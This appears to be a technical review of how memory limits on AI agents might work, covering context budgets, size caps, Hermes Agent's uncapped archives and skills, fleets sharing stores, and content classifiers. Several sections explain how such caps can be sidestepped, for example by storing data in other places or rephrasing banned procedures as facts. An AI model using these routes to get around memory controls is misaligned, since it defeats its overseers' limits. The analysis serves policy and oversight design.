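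When an agent is carrying out a task, the software goes through the relevant segments, starting with the most relevant. It shows each one in full if there is room, as an excerpt if only that fits, and otherwise leaves just its record in the timeline. Suppose three segments would each take another 900 tokens in full or 200 as an excerpt. With 2,700 tokens of room, all three appear in full. With 1,300, the first appears in full and the other two as excerpts. If the timeline itself gets too long, the model merges the oldest records, up to four at a time. As the budget shrinks, the prompt contains less raw text and more excerpts and summaries, but the store still contains everything.

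For questions about past conversations, the software instead fills the room with short pieces from the whole history that best match the question's words.

The next table gives scores in per cent for different context budgets. AppWorld tests agents on everyday tasks in apps, such as sending money, and the figures are for its 417 harder tasks. LongMemEval consists of questions about conversation histories of about 103,000 tokens.

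| Past text shown to the model | AppWorld, 4,000 tokens | AppWorld, 6,000 | LongMemEval, 4,000 | LongMemEval, 8,000 | LongMemEval, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest text only | 8.6 | 22.5 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 35.5 |
| Best keyword matches | 7.2 | 14.1 | 78.4 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Summary and retrieved notes | 26.1 | 43.6 | 50.7 | 70.2 | 86.8 |
| FlexA-Mem | 40.3 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 81.6 | 85.7 |

With the full history in the prompt, the model scored 62.1% on AppWorld and about 88% on LongMemEval. On LongMemEval, FlexA-Mem achieved most of the possible score with less than 4% of the history, and eight times as much text added fewer than 8 points. On AppWorld, it matched the full history with 6,000 tokens but lost 22 points when the budget fell to 4,000. The drop was steeper partly because the budget also has to cover the instructions and the agent's latest steps, so cutting it by a third removes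 more than a third of the room for memory.

Keyword search was among the best methods for recall and the worst for action. A question about an old conversation usually shares words with the passage that answers it. But an agent about to send money has no reason to search for its earlier login, and may log in again if that step is no longer in its context.

On the acting tasks, agents did almost as well with summaries alone as they did with the original text added. On 147 other AppWorld tasks with a budget of 4,000 tokens, they succeeded 76.2% of the time with the timeline alone and 76.9% with original text added. On LongMemEval, however, the timeline alone scored 41.4% at the same budget, compared with 78.0% for the full system. A short summary can list the steps an agent has taken, but it leaves out most of the specific facts someone might ask about, which are hard to compress.

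The success rate also leaves out how many steps the agents needed. On the same 147 tasks, they took an average of 26.9 steps with the full FlexA-Mem system, but only 16.0 with the whole history in view. An agent can often repeat work it has forgotten, so a tight budget may slow it down without stopping it. Memory mattered even less for fixing software, where agents resolved 62.3% of issues with only the newest text and 67.9% with the full history, perhaps because they could reread the project's files.

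None of these budgets limited what the agents stored. An agent that sees 4,000 tokens at each of 60 steps can read up to 240,000 tokens in one task. A context budget alone therefore wouldn't prevent an agent from collecting customer records if it could look them up a few at a time.

### Reading millions of tokens with a thousand-token memory

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a limit on everything the model carries forward. The system reads a long text in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. At each step, the model sees only a question, the current chunk and a memory of 1,024 tokens, which is slightly larger than Hermes Agent's notes file. It then replaces the memory with a new one. After the last chunk, it answers the question using only its memory.

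The researchers trained the model for this task with reinforcement learning. They based the reward only on the final answer and applied it to every memory update that had led to that answer.

The 7-billion-parameter version of MemAgent answered 81.25% of questions correctly when the text was 7,000 tokens long and 71.88% when it was 3.5 million. The longer text takes about 700 chunks and is roughly 3,400 times as long as the memory. Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a model designed for texts of up to a million tokens, fell from 61.72% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. This comparison favours MemAgent, because it was trained on questions made the same way as the test questions.

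MemAgent can use such a small memory because it is given the question before it starts reading. It can discard anything irrelevant to that question, so a size cap restricts it much less than it would restrict an agent that has to prepare for any question.

### When more notes lower performance

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) varied how many rules an agent could store, from 0 to 320. They also compared an agent that stores every rule it draws from experience with one that tests each rule before storing it, a method they call falsification-gated self-evolution.

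The gate tests a proposed rule on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 that check whether it applies too broadly, and 16 that the agent could already solve. The agent stores the rule only if it raises the score on the first group by at least 3 points, fails on at most 5% of the second, and lowers the score on the third by at most 1 point. Because the second group has only 16 tasks, a single failure exceeds the 5% limit.

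In one case, an agent learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". The rule raised the score on similar tasks by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 tests, because it also applied to requests to cancel an event or create a second one. After the software narrowed the rule to requests to change the time of a single matching event, it added 7.6 points and failed none of the tests. The tests can still let a faulty rule through, since a rule that fails on a tenth of such cases would pass 16 independent tests about 19% of the time.

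When the agent stored every rule, its success rate rose at first, then levelled off and fell as the store grew, while the violation rate kept rising. Tang and colleagues count a violation after storage each time a rule is used and doesn't have its expected effect.

With the gate, success reached about 70% to 72% at roughly 120 to 150 rules, with a violation rate of 4% to 5%. Adding more rules helped very little. Simple ways of keeping the store small, such as keeping only the newest rules, performed worse because they discarded useful ones. These figures are approximate and come from a diagnostic run, but they suggest that too many untested notes can be as much of a problem as too little space.

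The best memory size in this experiment, 120 to 150 rules, is moderate compared with 320 rules but would be far too large for Hermes Agent's notes file. One rule in the paper, about booking a return flight, is about 380 characters long. At that length, that many rules would take up about 46,000 to 57,000 characters, more than twenty times the file's limit, and the file could hold only five.

### When shorter notes lower performance

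In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for long, detailed memory stores. They warn of "brevity bias", the tendency of automatic methods to turn instructions into short, generic advice. In earlier research they cite, a method for improving software-testing instructions kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Such advice leaves out the details and common mistakes that an agent needs to know.

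Their most dramatic evidence is an example of what they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, whose curator rewrites the whole memory after each task, on AppWorld:

| | Size of the store | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No stored notes | | 63.7% |
| After step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| After the next rewrite | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

A single rewrite removed more than 99% of the text and left the agent 6.6 points worse off than it had been without notes.

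Zhang and colleagues say that people often benefit from concise generalisations, but language models do better with long contexts because they can pick out what is relevant themselves. Their system, ACE, stores separate entries and counts how often each has helped or done harm. It adds and edits entries individually and merges duplicates, so one bad rewrite can't erase everything. In their tests with DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent completed 41.5% of AppWorld's harder tasks without adaptation. For the same model and tasks, Tang and colleagues list scores of 52.3% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 66.7% with ACE. ACE also outperformed other methods on financial tasks by an average of 8.6%.

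These results don't show that length itself helped, because ACE also reflects on its experience in a separate step and edits its notes differently. The collapse also doesn't show that 122 tokens are too few, because the 122 tokens on AppWorld were what remained after a careless rewrite, not the best notes of that length. The short program that solves the Game of 24 is about that long. MemAgent also replaces its entire memory each time, up to 700 times in a row, but its training rewarded it for keeping what it would need.

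*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested more directly whether a short note can be worse than none. In one example, an agent has to add up the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. The correct total is $46, but somebody misleads the agent into thinking the pens together cost $27, so it arrives at $55. The software then compresses the conversation into a short note. In a later session, a user points out where the error was without giving the right answer.

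If the note contains only the wrong total, $55, the agent can't work out the correct one. With an empty store, the agent says it doesn't know. With the note, four of the eight models confidently repeated $55, while the other four usually declined to answer. But when the software required an answer, those other four also gave the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time, which they never did with an empty store. Neither the note nor the empty store led to the right answer, so the note was worse only in that a confident error is worse than admitting ignorance.

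The agents could correct the error when a note of the same size listed the quantities and prices instead of the total. Adding irrelevant text to the note that gave the total made no difference, so the improvement came from the note's content. The agents recovered the right answer 49% to 88% of the time when a weaker model wrote the itemized note from a one-line instruction, and every time when one of the strongest models wrote it.

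Kwon planted the errors and decided what each note would leave out, so the experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often. A tight memory limit probably makes such mistakes more likely. "The total is $55" takes 16 characters, while "7 notebooks at $4, 9 pens at $2" takes 31, so an agent short of space may keep only the conclusion.

### What gives the curve its shape

The effect of a store's size depends on the task, so a small store can work well on one task and do harm on another. For the Game of 24, performance rises in nearly a single step. A store of less than about 350 bytes may be too small for the program, and space beyond that isn't needed. For random account numbers, performance rises linearly, since every additional 27 bits or so hold one more number. Most work involves both general rules and particular details, so performance is likely to rise quickly as the first rules fit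 and then more slowly as details accumulate. It may fall again if the agent also stores stale or misleading notes. Detailed notes help in AppWorld partly because each app has its own commands, which a general strategy doesn't contain.

Performance at a given memory budget also depends on the compression method. At a 25% budget, agents kept 58.5% of their earlier score with one method and 84.1% with another. Any measured score is therefore a lower limit on what agents can achieve with that much memory, since a better compression method could raise it.

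A better model can also improve performance, but only where the store contains something it can use. Kwon gradually removed the original figures from notes of a fixed size. A stronger model had no advantage when the notes contained all of the figures or none of them, but recovered the right answer 46 percentage points more often when they contained some. The cap matters most for agents that have room for only part of what they need, and for them a stronger model can undo much of the cap's effect.

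To choose a safe memory size, a regulator would therefore need a curve for the dangerous task itself, measured with the best available compression and measured again for each new model. A curve for household tasks or questions about conversations would not be enough. Even with the right curve, a lower cap would not always make an agent less capable. An agent that has to discard its worst notes to stay within the limit may improve, as with Ramji and colleagues' small selection of strategies.

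## Which stored information a limit has to count

A size cap limits only the storage it counts. Guarantees based on a limit of *n* bits assume that the agent's past can affect its future only through those bits. Most working agents can also keep information from the past in several other places, so anyone setting a cap has to decide which stores it covers before choosing a number.

### Where an agent's past can survive

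Something works as a store if the agent's activity can change it and a later session can read it. Notes files meet both conditions, as do folders of skills the agent writes for itself and searchable transcripts, which the software saves whether or not the agent chooses to keep them.

Project files also store information. When an agent fixes a bug, the fix stays in the code, so the next session starts from the corrected program and needs no note about it. The agent may also edit the project's context file, which later sessions load automatically. Nous Research advises against saving anything in Hermes Agent's notes that such a file already contains, so some of what the agent relies on is deliberately kept out of the size-limited notes.

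Connected services can also hold records of an agent's past. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI systems to connect to calendars, email, file storage and other services. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the American think tank New America, gives the example of an agent that books a doctor's appointment. The agent finds the user's preference for mornings in a calendar, their usual means of transport in a navigation app and their insurance details in a health app. The brief argues that when data is spread over several services like this, it is hard even to identify what an agent has collected. It argues from the design of such systems and offers no measurements, but the same difficulty clearly applies to adding up how many bytes an agent has stored.

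An agent's stored information can also come from another agent. Hermes Agent, for example, can import conversations from two other coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and continue them. If a developer trains an adapter on an agent's records, the adapter also stores information. Tan and colleagues estimate that an adapter of a common size could hold about 10 megabytes, roughly 4,500 times as much as Hermes Agent's notes file. Training the next version of the model on the agent's conversations could preserve some of their contents in the weights, even after the files are deleted.

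A cap can't sensibly count all of this. A coding agent's job is to write files, and a 2,200-byte limit on all its lasting changes would stop it after about fifty lines. A developer can instead start each session from a fresh copy of the machine and add only the capped store. This works for an agent that answers questions from a database it cannot change, but not for one that has to continue yesterday's program or update a customer's address, because the results of that work have to last.

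### Content and references

A store can contain information or only its location. A 100-byte web address can lead to a document of any size. One of Nous Research's examples is a request to save the location of an Obsidian vault, a folder where a note-taking program keeps its user's notes. The location, `/srv/vault`, is ten characters long, while the folder may hold thousands of pages. Another sample note gives the location of a login key in 22 characters, while a key file of that type is usually about 400 bytes.

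To decide whether a limit should count the whole folder or only the ten characters that point to it, one can ask whether the folder's contents would differ if the agent had had different experiences. A published software manual would be the same whatever the agent had experienced. If the agent selects one manual out of a million, its choice carries about 20 bits of information about its past, and the manual's text adds none. If the agent adds its own notes to a folder, the contents do depend on its experiences, so the limit should count all of them.

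This test is less useful for bounding ability. The right manual may let an agent do something it couldn't do before, especially if finding it took a long search. The manual's address then works like the short hints that elicit an ability from a model, except that the knowledge is on the web instead of in the weights.

A reference can also stay the same while the document it points to changes. Hermes Agent can install a skill from a web address, and an update fetches the skill from that address again, though somebody may have rewritten it since. The software records a hash, a short code computed from the exact text, so it can detect the change. A rule that counted only references could require a hash for each one. Testers would then at least know whether an agent was still reading the same documents as when they examined it.

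### What Hermes Agent keeps

Hermes Agent's two capped files hold 3,575 characters between them. Its other stores are much larger:

| Store | What it contains | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|
| Notes file | notes on projects, machines and lessons learned | 2,200 characters |
| User profile | the user's preferences and habits | 1,375 characters |
| Session archive | every conversation in full, with the results of tools | none by default |
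| Skills | procedures, scripts and reference files | 100,000 characters for each skill's main file |
| External memory provider (optional) | conversations, or facts drawn from them | depends on the provider |

The conversation archive is usually the largest store. According to Nous Research's *Sessions*, the software saves every conversation in a database, which the agent can search by keyword to read the original messages. One database, including its search index, reached 384 megabytes after about a thousand sessions, more than 100,000 times the size of the two capped files. Some busy installations reached several gigabytes within weeks.

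An operator can have the software delete old conversations, but this setting is off by default. When it is on, the software deletes a conversation only if the session has ended and there has been no activity for 90 days. A chat on a messaging service remains a single open session until the user starts a new one, so it may never be deleted. Compressing a long conversation doesn't shrink the archive either, because it shortens only what the model sees and the full text stays in the database.

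The archive matters far more than the notes for the bank that wants to keep customer data from passing between sessions. An agent that looks up 50 customers a day would, by the fifth day, have archived more than the 208 records that fit into a 2,200-byte file, even if it wrote no notes. On a shared installation, anyone allowed to talk to the agent could also ask it to find and read other users' conversations.

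Skills are the agent's procedural memory. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent writes one when it has worked out a procedure worth repeating, got past an error or received a correction from the user. The prompt includes only an index of skill names and brief descriptions, and the agent opens a skill's full text when it needs it. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Skill Authoring*, a skill's main file is typically 8,000 to 14,000 characters long, four to six times the capacity of the notes file, with an enforced maximum of 100,000.

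Longer material goes into separate reference files. If a user asks the agent to study a book, the agent can write a skill with one condensed file for each chapter. The software warns the agent when a main file exceeds about 24,000 characters or a skill has more than 60 reference files, but it doesn't block the write. Nous Research describes no limit on the number of skills.

An operator can also add one of the services listed in Nous Research's *Memory Providers*. The software then sends each exchange to that provider and copies everything in the agent's capped notes file there. Mem0 by default shortens each message to 450 characters before it extracts facts, and Supermemory returns at most ten memories at a time, but neither limit caps the total stored. A thousand messages of 450 characters come to 450,000 characters, about 200 times what fits in the notes file.

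The 2,200-character cap limits how much of its own notes the agent receives at the start of every session. But the agent can look up far more right afterward, and the cap encourages it to keep information elsewhere. If a recurring task always needs a certain location, Nous Research recommends saving that location in a skill, partly because skills don't count toward the cap.

### Layers that change separately

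Deleting a note doesn't remove what the same experience left in other stores. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, describes an agent as a stack of five layers that can change: the model's original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, a self-description that the agent may be able to edit, its memory, and any changes to its weights after release. For each layer, Tallam estimates four properties on a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them into a score for how hard the layer is to govern:

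score = rate of change × effect on behaviour × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

| Layer | Rate of change | Effect on behaviour | Reversibility | Visibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
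| Changes to weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these scores as illustrations and did not measure them, so their exact values mean little, but the reasoning behind them is more useful. A reviewer can easily read an agent's self-description and restore an earlier version. The reviewer can also read the agent's stored memories, but won't know how strongly each one will affect later decisions.

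The formula has no term for size, although size affects visibility. A person can read a full notes file of 2,200 characters in about a minute and a half, but nobody will read 384 megabytes of transcripts. Giving memory a single value hides this difference, which is one of the better arguments for keeping a store small.

In a small experiment, Tallam gave an agent using GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam then replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and the agent stored memories while a user repeatedly asked for speed. Finally, Tallam restored the careful self-description but kept the memories. Another model rated the agent's answers to five workplace dilemmas, such as whether to approve a contract with a vague clause, from 1 to 7 for how strongly they showed the quick, decisive style. The average rating was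 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the replacement and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the increase remained.

The experiment did not test an agent that kept the careful self-description throughout and received the same requests from the user. One of those requests was to remember that speed matters more than completeness. Such an agent might have stored that request and become just as hasty, in which case the edited description contributed nothing to the lasting change. It is also unsurprising that an agent follows a preference it has been asked to remember. Still, the memories went on affecting the agent after Tallam had reset the file that was easiest to see, and a cap on that file alone would have left them untouched too.

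### One agent or a fleet

A cap must also define whose memory it limits. Hermes Agent keeps separate notes for each profile, and one user may have a profile for programming and another for writing. Nous Research warns against running two agents on the same memory, because each would build on the other's automatic entries until the notes no longer reflected what either had intended. But operators can give a group of agents one folder for new skills, so that all of them can use a procedure that one agent writes.

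If a memory limit applies to each agent separately, a thousand agents with 2 kilobytes each can together hold 2 megabytes. At 208 records per notes file, 49 agents could hold the records of all 10,000 bank customers.

How much this matters depends on which stores each agent can read. Agents that share no store and cannot read one another's notes each act on only 2 kilobytes. Agents that pool their notes can learn things that none of them could learn alone. In the puzzle with 1,000 switches and a lamp, an agent that sees one observation a day and carries 2,200 bytes from one day to the next is below Raz's threshold of 5,000 bytes. Fifteen such agents with a common store have 33,000 bytes, slightly more than the 31,250 that compact elimination needs.

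Applying the original 2-kilobyte limit to the whole fleet would be far too strict, since each of the thousand agents would get only two bytes. A more workable rule would count, for each agent, all the stores it can read. An isolated agent would then have 2 kilobytes, and an agent in a fully connected fleet would have 2 megabytes. If all the agents had identical notes, the rule could count them once, because the copies add no information.

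### The amount held and the amount written

Hermes Agent's cap applies to what the file contains at any one time. An agent that replaced the whole file every day would write about 800,000 characters in a year without exceeding the cap. MemAgent could write about 700,000 tokens while reading its longest documents, although it never held more than 1,024 at once.

A limit meant to keep an agent close to the version that testers examined should count what the agent stores at any one time, because deleted notes no longer affect the agent unless another store has a copy. If the purpose is to keep customer data from leaving a bank, the total stored over time matters more, because an agent that can pass on the contents of its store can then refill it.

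A limit on the total amount an agent can write would discourage corrections. Replacing an outdated port number would use as much of the allowance as recording a new one, and an agent near its limit might have to leave the error in place. An allowance that renews each week would reduce this problem. It would also cap how much text reviewers have to read. A thousand agents that each rewrite 2,200 characters a day produce around 370,000 words daily, or about 24 hours of reading.

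### When a stronger model reads the same bytes

If a developer replaces an agent's model but keeps its memory store, the agent stays within its memory cap, but its behaviour may change considerably because the effect of a given number of bytes depends on the model. Hermes Agent lets one model read what another wrote. If a small model keeps failing to save notes, Nous Research recommends using a stronger one for setup, since the small model can still read the notes afterwards. Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one is the greater safety concern, because the stronger model may inherit notes that testers examined only with the weaker one.

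A rule could require emptying the agent's memory store whenever its model changes. This would remove anything dangerous, but the agent would also have to relearn harmless details such as server names and port numbers. The alternative is to test the new model with the old store before release. Separate tests of the old agent and of the new model with an empty store would not cover that combination.

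An uncapped archive makes the problem harder because it keeps full transcripts, not just the notes the old model selected, and a better model may draw lessons from them that the old one missed. At four bytes per token, 384 megabytes is at most 96 million tokens. A model with a context window of a million tokens could read them in about a hundred sessions, then write the most useful lessons into a notes file of 2,200 characters.

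## Limiting the kind of content an agent may store

A content limit restricts what kind of information an agent may store, whatever its size. For example, a bank could forbid its agent to save anything about a customer. Unlike a size cap, a content limit could keep out even a single password, as long as a person or program recognises the password when the agent tries to save it.

### How a check on new entries works

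A content limit lists either the kinds of content an agent may store or the kinds it may not. Listing the permitted kinds is safer when nobody can foresee what the agent will try to save, because it excludes anything not on the list, but it also excludes more harmless notes.

When the agent tries to save an entry, a human reviewer or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) compares it with the list. Suppose the bank's agent proposes the note "Export for account 48213377 failed until I put the day before the month". The check can accept it, reject it, or rewrite it as "Exports need the day before the month", which keeps the lesson and removes the customer data.

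The check belongs in the software between the agent and its store. If the rule is only an instruction in the prompt, the model that proposes a note also decides whether the rule allows it. The check also has to cover combinations of entries. One note might give a customer's name and street, and another might record that the only customer in that street is in debt. Together the notes reveal a named person's debt, although neither does so alone.

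Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, tested an automatic check. Their software splits a conversation into separate statements and gives each statement *m* five scores between 0 and 1: how useful it may be later (*U*), how well the conversation supports it (*C*), how much it differs from existing entries (*N*), how recent it is (*R*) and what type of content it is (*T*). It then adds up the scores, using weights learned from examples:

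*S*(*m*) = *w*₁*U* + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*N* + *w*₄*R* + *w*₅*T*

If the total reaches a threshold, the software stores the statement or merges it with a conflicting older entry. Otherwise, it rejects the statement.

Simple word patterns determine the type score, which is high for lasting preferences and facts about identity and low for passing moods. This was the most useful of the five scores. Removing it lowered F1, a 0-to-1 measure that combines both kinds of error, from 0.583 to 0.476, while removing any other score lowered F1 by at most 0.028.

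Even so, only 41.7% of the statements the check admitted belonged in the store, although it admitted 97.2% of all the statements that belonged there. On a test set of 225 statements, those rates correspond to 84 admissions, 49 of them wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had tuned the check to keep useful memories rather than to enforce a ban. A higher threshold would keep out more unwanted statements but also lose more useful ones.

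Even a much better classifier would make mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 50 notes a day, one of them forbidden, and the classifier catches 95% of forbidden notes. About 18 will get through in a year. That may be acceptable if the aim is to stop the agent from building up a customer database, but even one is too many if it contains the database's password. A size cap avoids these errors because software can count bytes exactly.

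### Three candidate rules

A rule that allows only facts about the user would reduce the store to a personal profile. It is meant to prevent the agent from learning about machines, projects and tasks, while letting it remember that the user is a vegetarian or likes short answers. The rule would seriously hamper an agent that does technical work. It would forbid Nous Research's sample notes about a server's operating system, its unusual port and the move to a new database, so the agent would have to rediscover these facts in every session. The rule also permits the most private information, and it is easy to get around because an instruction can be written as a preference. "The user wants Docker commands run without sudo" is a fact about the user, but it has the same effect as the forbidden note "Don't use sudo for Docker commands".

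A ban on storing procedures and strategies targets ability more directly. The agent could keep server names and dates but not instructions, so it could not keep skill libraries or documents like Dynamic Cheatsheet's. It might then repeat mistakes it had already learned to avoid. How much ability it would lose depends on how much of the benefit of memory comes from procedures.

Banning only executable code is the narrowest of these rules and the easiest to check, since software can recognise most code. It would prevent the agent from building up tools that run unchanged in later sessions, and from keeping harmful programs in the store. The agent would mainly lose the ability to repeat operations exactly. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns to operate traffic-simulation software. Its skills combine written instructions with scripts for operations that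 have to run identically each time. Without the scripts, the model would have to write that code again for each task and could introduce new errors.

For short programs, a ban on storing code would hardly limit what an agent can learn. An agent could replace the 350-byte program for the Game of 24 with the reminder "Write a Python program that tries every combination", which takes only 51 characters. This would probably have been enough for GPT-4o, which wrote such a program without any notes.

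### Which kind of memory carries the gain

The agent in *SimSkill* practised for about 80 hours and accumulated 150 skills and 153 pages of facts. Liu and colleagues then tested it on 40 new tasks with all, part or none of its memory. With one model, it solved 34 tasks without memory, 35 with facts alone, 37 with procedures alone and 38 with both. With a second model, it solved 16, 19, 20 and 23. A ban on procedures would have preserved one of the four additional tasks that the agent solved with full memory using the first model, and three of the seven using the second. These differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

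Facts matter more when an agent answers questions about past conversations. *RecMem* (2026) reports a score of 81.1 for a system that stores both facts and summaries of episodes. Removing the facts lowered the score to 70.6, while removing the summaries lowered it only to 79.9. A ban on storing procedures would have little effect on such a system's performance, because its task is to recall what people said.

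Neither result shows what happens if an agent that may not store procedures keeps records of its earlier work instead. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared records with procedures on ALFWorld's household tasks. In one condition, the agent received complete step-by-step records of correct runs on similar tasks. In another, it received scripts, which are general procedures that a model had written from such records. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

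| Model and set of tasks | No memory | Scripts | Records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, development set | 39.3 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o, test set | 42.1 | 56.4 | 74.3 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, development set | 39.2 | 56.1 | 69.3 | 82.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, test set | 35.0 | 53.6 | 71.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, development set | 44.9 | 66.2 | 64.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, test set | 41.3 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 77.2 |

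Records alone provided 79% to 93% of the gain from having both records and written procedures on the test set, and 48% to 69% on the development set. So an agent that obeyed a ban on written procedures could still have kept between about half and nearly all of the benefit.

With all three models Fang and colleagues tested, scripts did worse on the test set than on the development set and records did better, which contradicts their claim that scripts generalise better to the test set. The experiment probably overstates how well records would work, because they came from correct runs in the training data, and an agent's own history would include failures. Fang and colleagues call both forms procedural memory, so a rule that adopted their definition would forbid the complete records too.

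Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMEM*, separated the two kinds of memory in a different way. Their agent's persistent store contains only records of successful runs. While the agent works, it looks up situations similar to its current one, and the model writes a short strategy based on what happened next in those runs. The strategy lasts for one step or a few steps, and the software then discards it. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ALFWorld with a new strategy at every step, then removed parts of the system:

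| What the agent uses | Tasks solved | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records and fresh strategies | 65.5% | 6,000 |
| Stored records only | 59.3% | 3,800 |
| Fresh strategies only, without records | 34.8% | 3,900 |
| Neither | 45.2% | 2,100 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the agent needs both past records and abstracted strategies. Without records, the model had to generate strategies from its current situation alone. These strategies were often based on misunderstandings, so the agent did worse than it did with no memory.

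However, this agent never stores strategies, so it could still solve 65.5% of the tasks under a ban on storing them. The ban would affect only agents that would otherwise write their strategies in advance, and such agents have little advantage. ReasoningBank, which stores finished strategies, solved 49.3% of the same tasks, and Synapse, which stores complete records, solved 52.1%.

The choice of what to store mattered more when Gemma-3-27B used memories that the Qwen model had produced. Gemma solved 36.7% of the tasks without memory, 45.2% with Qwen's strategies and 35.0% with the raw records. When it wrote its own strategies from those records, it solved 47.4%. The raw records helped Gemma only after it had turned them into strategies, which then worked at least as well as Qwen's.

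Stored strategies can also do harm. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) found that strategies often get worse as an agent keeps revising them. On the shopping test WebShop, an agent's success rate fell from 64% with procedures distilled from 8 examples to 20% with procedures distilled from 128, no better than with no memory. Performance with raw records did not collapse this way. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B scored 66% without memory, 73% with all its records, and 65% to 68% with three methods that distil them. One of these, ACE, reached 76% in a version that had access to the correct solutions.

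In another of their experiments, which used visual puzzles, some agents could choose whether to keep raw examples, delete them or distil them into general lessons. These agents mostly kept the examples, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to distil every time. Removing the option to distil made no difference, so a ban on storing strategies would not have hurt these agents.

The ban could do more harm elsewhere for two reasons. The first is that raw records are harder to find again. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) tested searches for past runs with a similar structure. When the objects in the task were unfamiliar, the quality of the results fell from 84% to 59% for methods that had done well on familiar ones. It fell by only 11 points for searches that used abstracted procedures. The benchmark measures whether the search finds the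 right run, not whether the agent then completes the task.

The other reason is that full records take up a lot of space. The AdaMEM agent had 1,596 stored records for ALFWorld. Even at 1,000 characters each, they would take up more than 700 times as much space as Hermes Agent's notes file. An agent under a tight size cap cannot keep its records in full, so the cap and a ban on strategies together would restrict it more than either would alone, unless it can put the same lessons into short entries of a permitted kind.

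### One lesson in four forms

Suppose an agent has to upload a 12-megabyte report, and the upload fails. The agent splits the file into smaller parts, and these go through. It could save the lesson in any of these forms:

| Form | Entry | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `split -C 4M report.csv part_; for f in part_*; do upload $f; done` | 65 |
| Advice | Split reports into parts under 5 MB before uploading them. | 58 |
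| Record of what worked | 3 March: upload of 12 MB report failed; three 4 MB parts went through. | 70 |
| Fact about the environment | The upload server rejects files over 5 MB. | 42 |

A ban on code excludes only the command. A ban on procedures excludes the command and the advice but permits the record and the fact. A rule that allows only facts about the user excludes all four, but the agent could still write "The user wants reports uploaded in parts under 5 MB", which may well be true.

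A model that reads the fact before its next upload can work out the advice itself, because splitting the file is the obvious response. As with the note about a server's unusual port, the model lacks only the number. In terms of conditional description length, the advice adds very few bits to the fact. The ban therefore removes the part of the lesson that the model can most easily replace.

From the record, the agent must instead infer the cause of the failure. The two attempts differed in file size, so size is the likely cause. The exact limit could be anywhere from 4 to 12 megabytes, but the agent can stay within it by using 4-megabyte parts again. A longer record would leave even less to infer. A complete log of a successful run lists every action in order, so the agent can follow it as a procedure.

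The AdaMEM agent uses a model with only 4 billion parameters to make this inference whenever it writes a strategy from stored records. People who design memory systems often want agents to draw such conclusions. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles hundreds of return requests and concludes that customers who receive damaged goods within seven days qualify for an express replacement. If a rule forbade the agent to store that conclusion, the agent could infer it again from the individual cases.

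A weaker model might fail to see what the fact implies, so it would lose more under a ban on procedures. The ban therefore becomes less effective as models improve, even if the rule and the stored contents stay the same. The ban would still have some effect, because the agent has to work out the procedure again each time and may get it wrong. In the AdaMEM experiment, writing fresh strategies raised tokens per step from 3,800 to 6,000.

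The rule would prevent the learning itself only if it also forbade records of successful work and facts about the environment, and an agent could then remember hardly anything about its job. A narrower ban, such as one on notes about breaking into computers, would restrict the agent less but has the same weakness. The fact that a server still runs an outdated program is ordinary information for a system administrator, but a model that knows the program's flaws can use it to devise an attack. More generally, text that looks harmless can contain information that its reader doesn't notice.

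### Privacy rules as content limits

Existing limits on content are meant to protect privacy, not to restrict what an agent can do. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) contains two that apply to an agent's memory. Under purpose limitation, an organisation may collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Under data minimisation, it may process only the data it needs for those purposes. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* adds that an organisation should use personal data only if it has no other reasonable way to achieve its purpose, and should keep the data as briefly as possible.

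Under these principles, whether an agent may store a piece of information depends on what the agent is for. A clinic's agent may have to store a patient's allergy, while a bank's agent normally has no reason to. A classifier therefore cannot apply the law using only the text of an entry.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the United Kingdom, warns organisations in *Data protection and privacy risks* not to give an agent access to personal information merely because it might be useful later. This standard is difficult for a memory system to meet, since an agent usually saves a note for exactly that reason. The ICO also points out that an agent may infer sensitive information, such as a person's health, even if the agent's purpose has nothing to do with health. It says it is unclear which technical measures will let agents do their work while complying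 with data protection principles.

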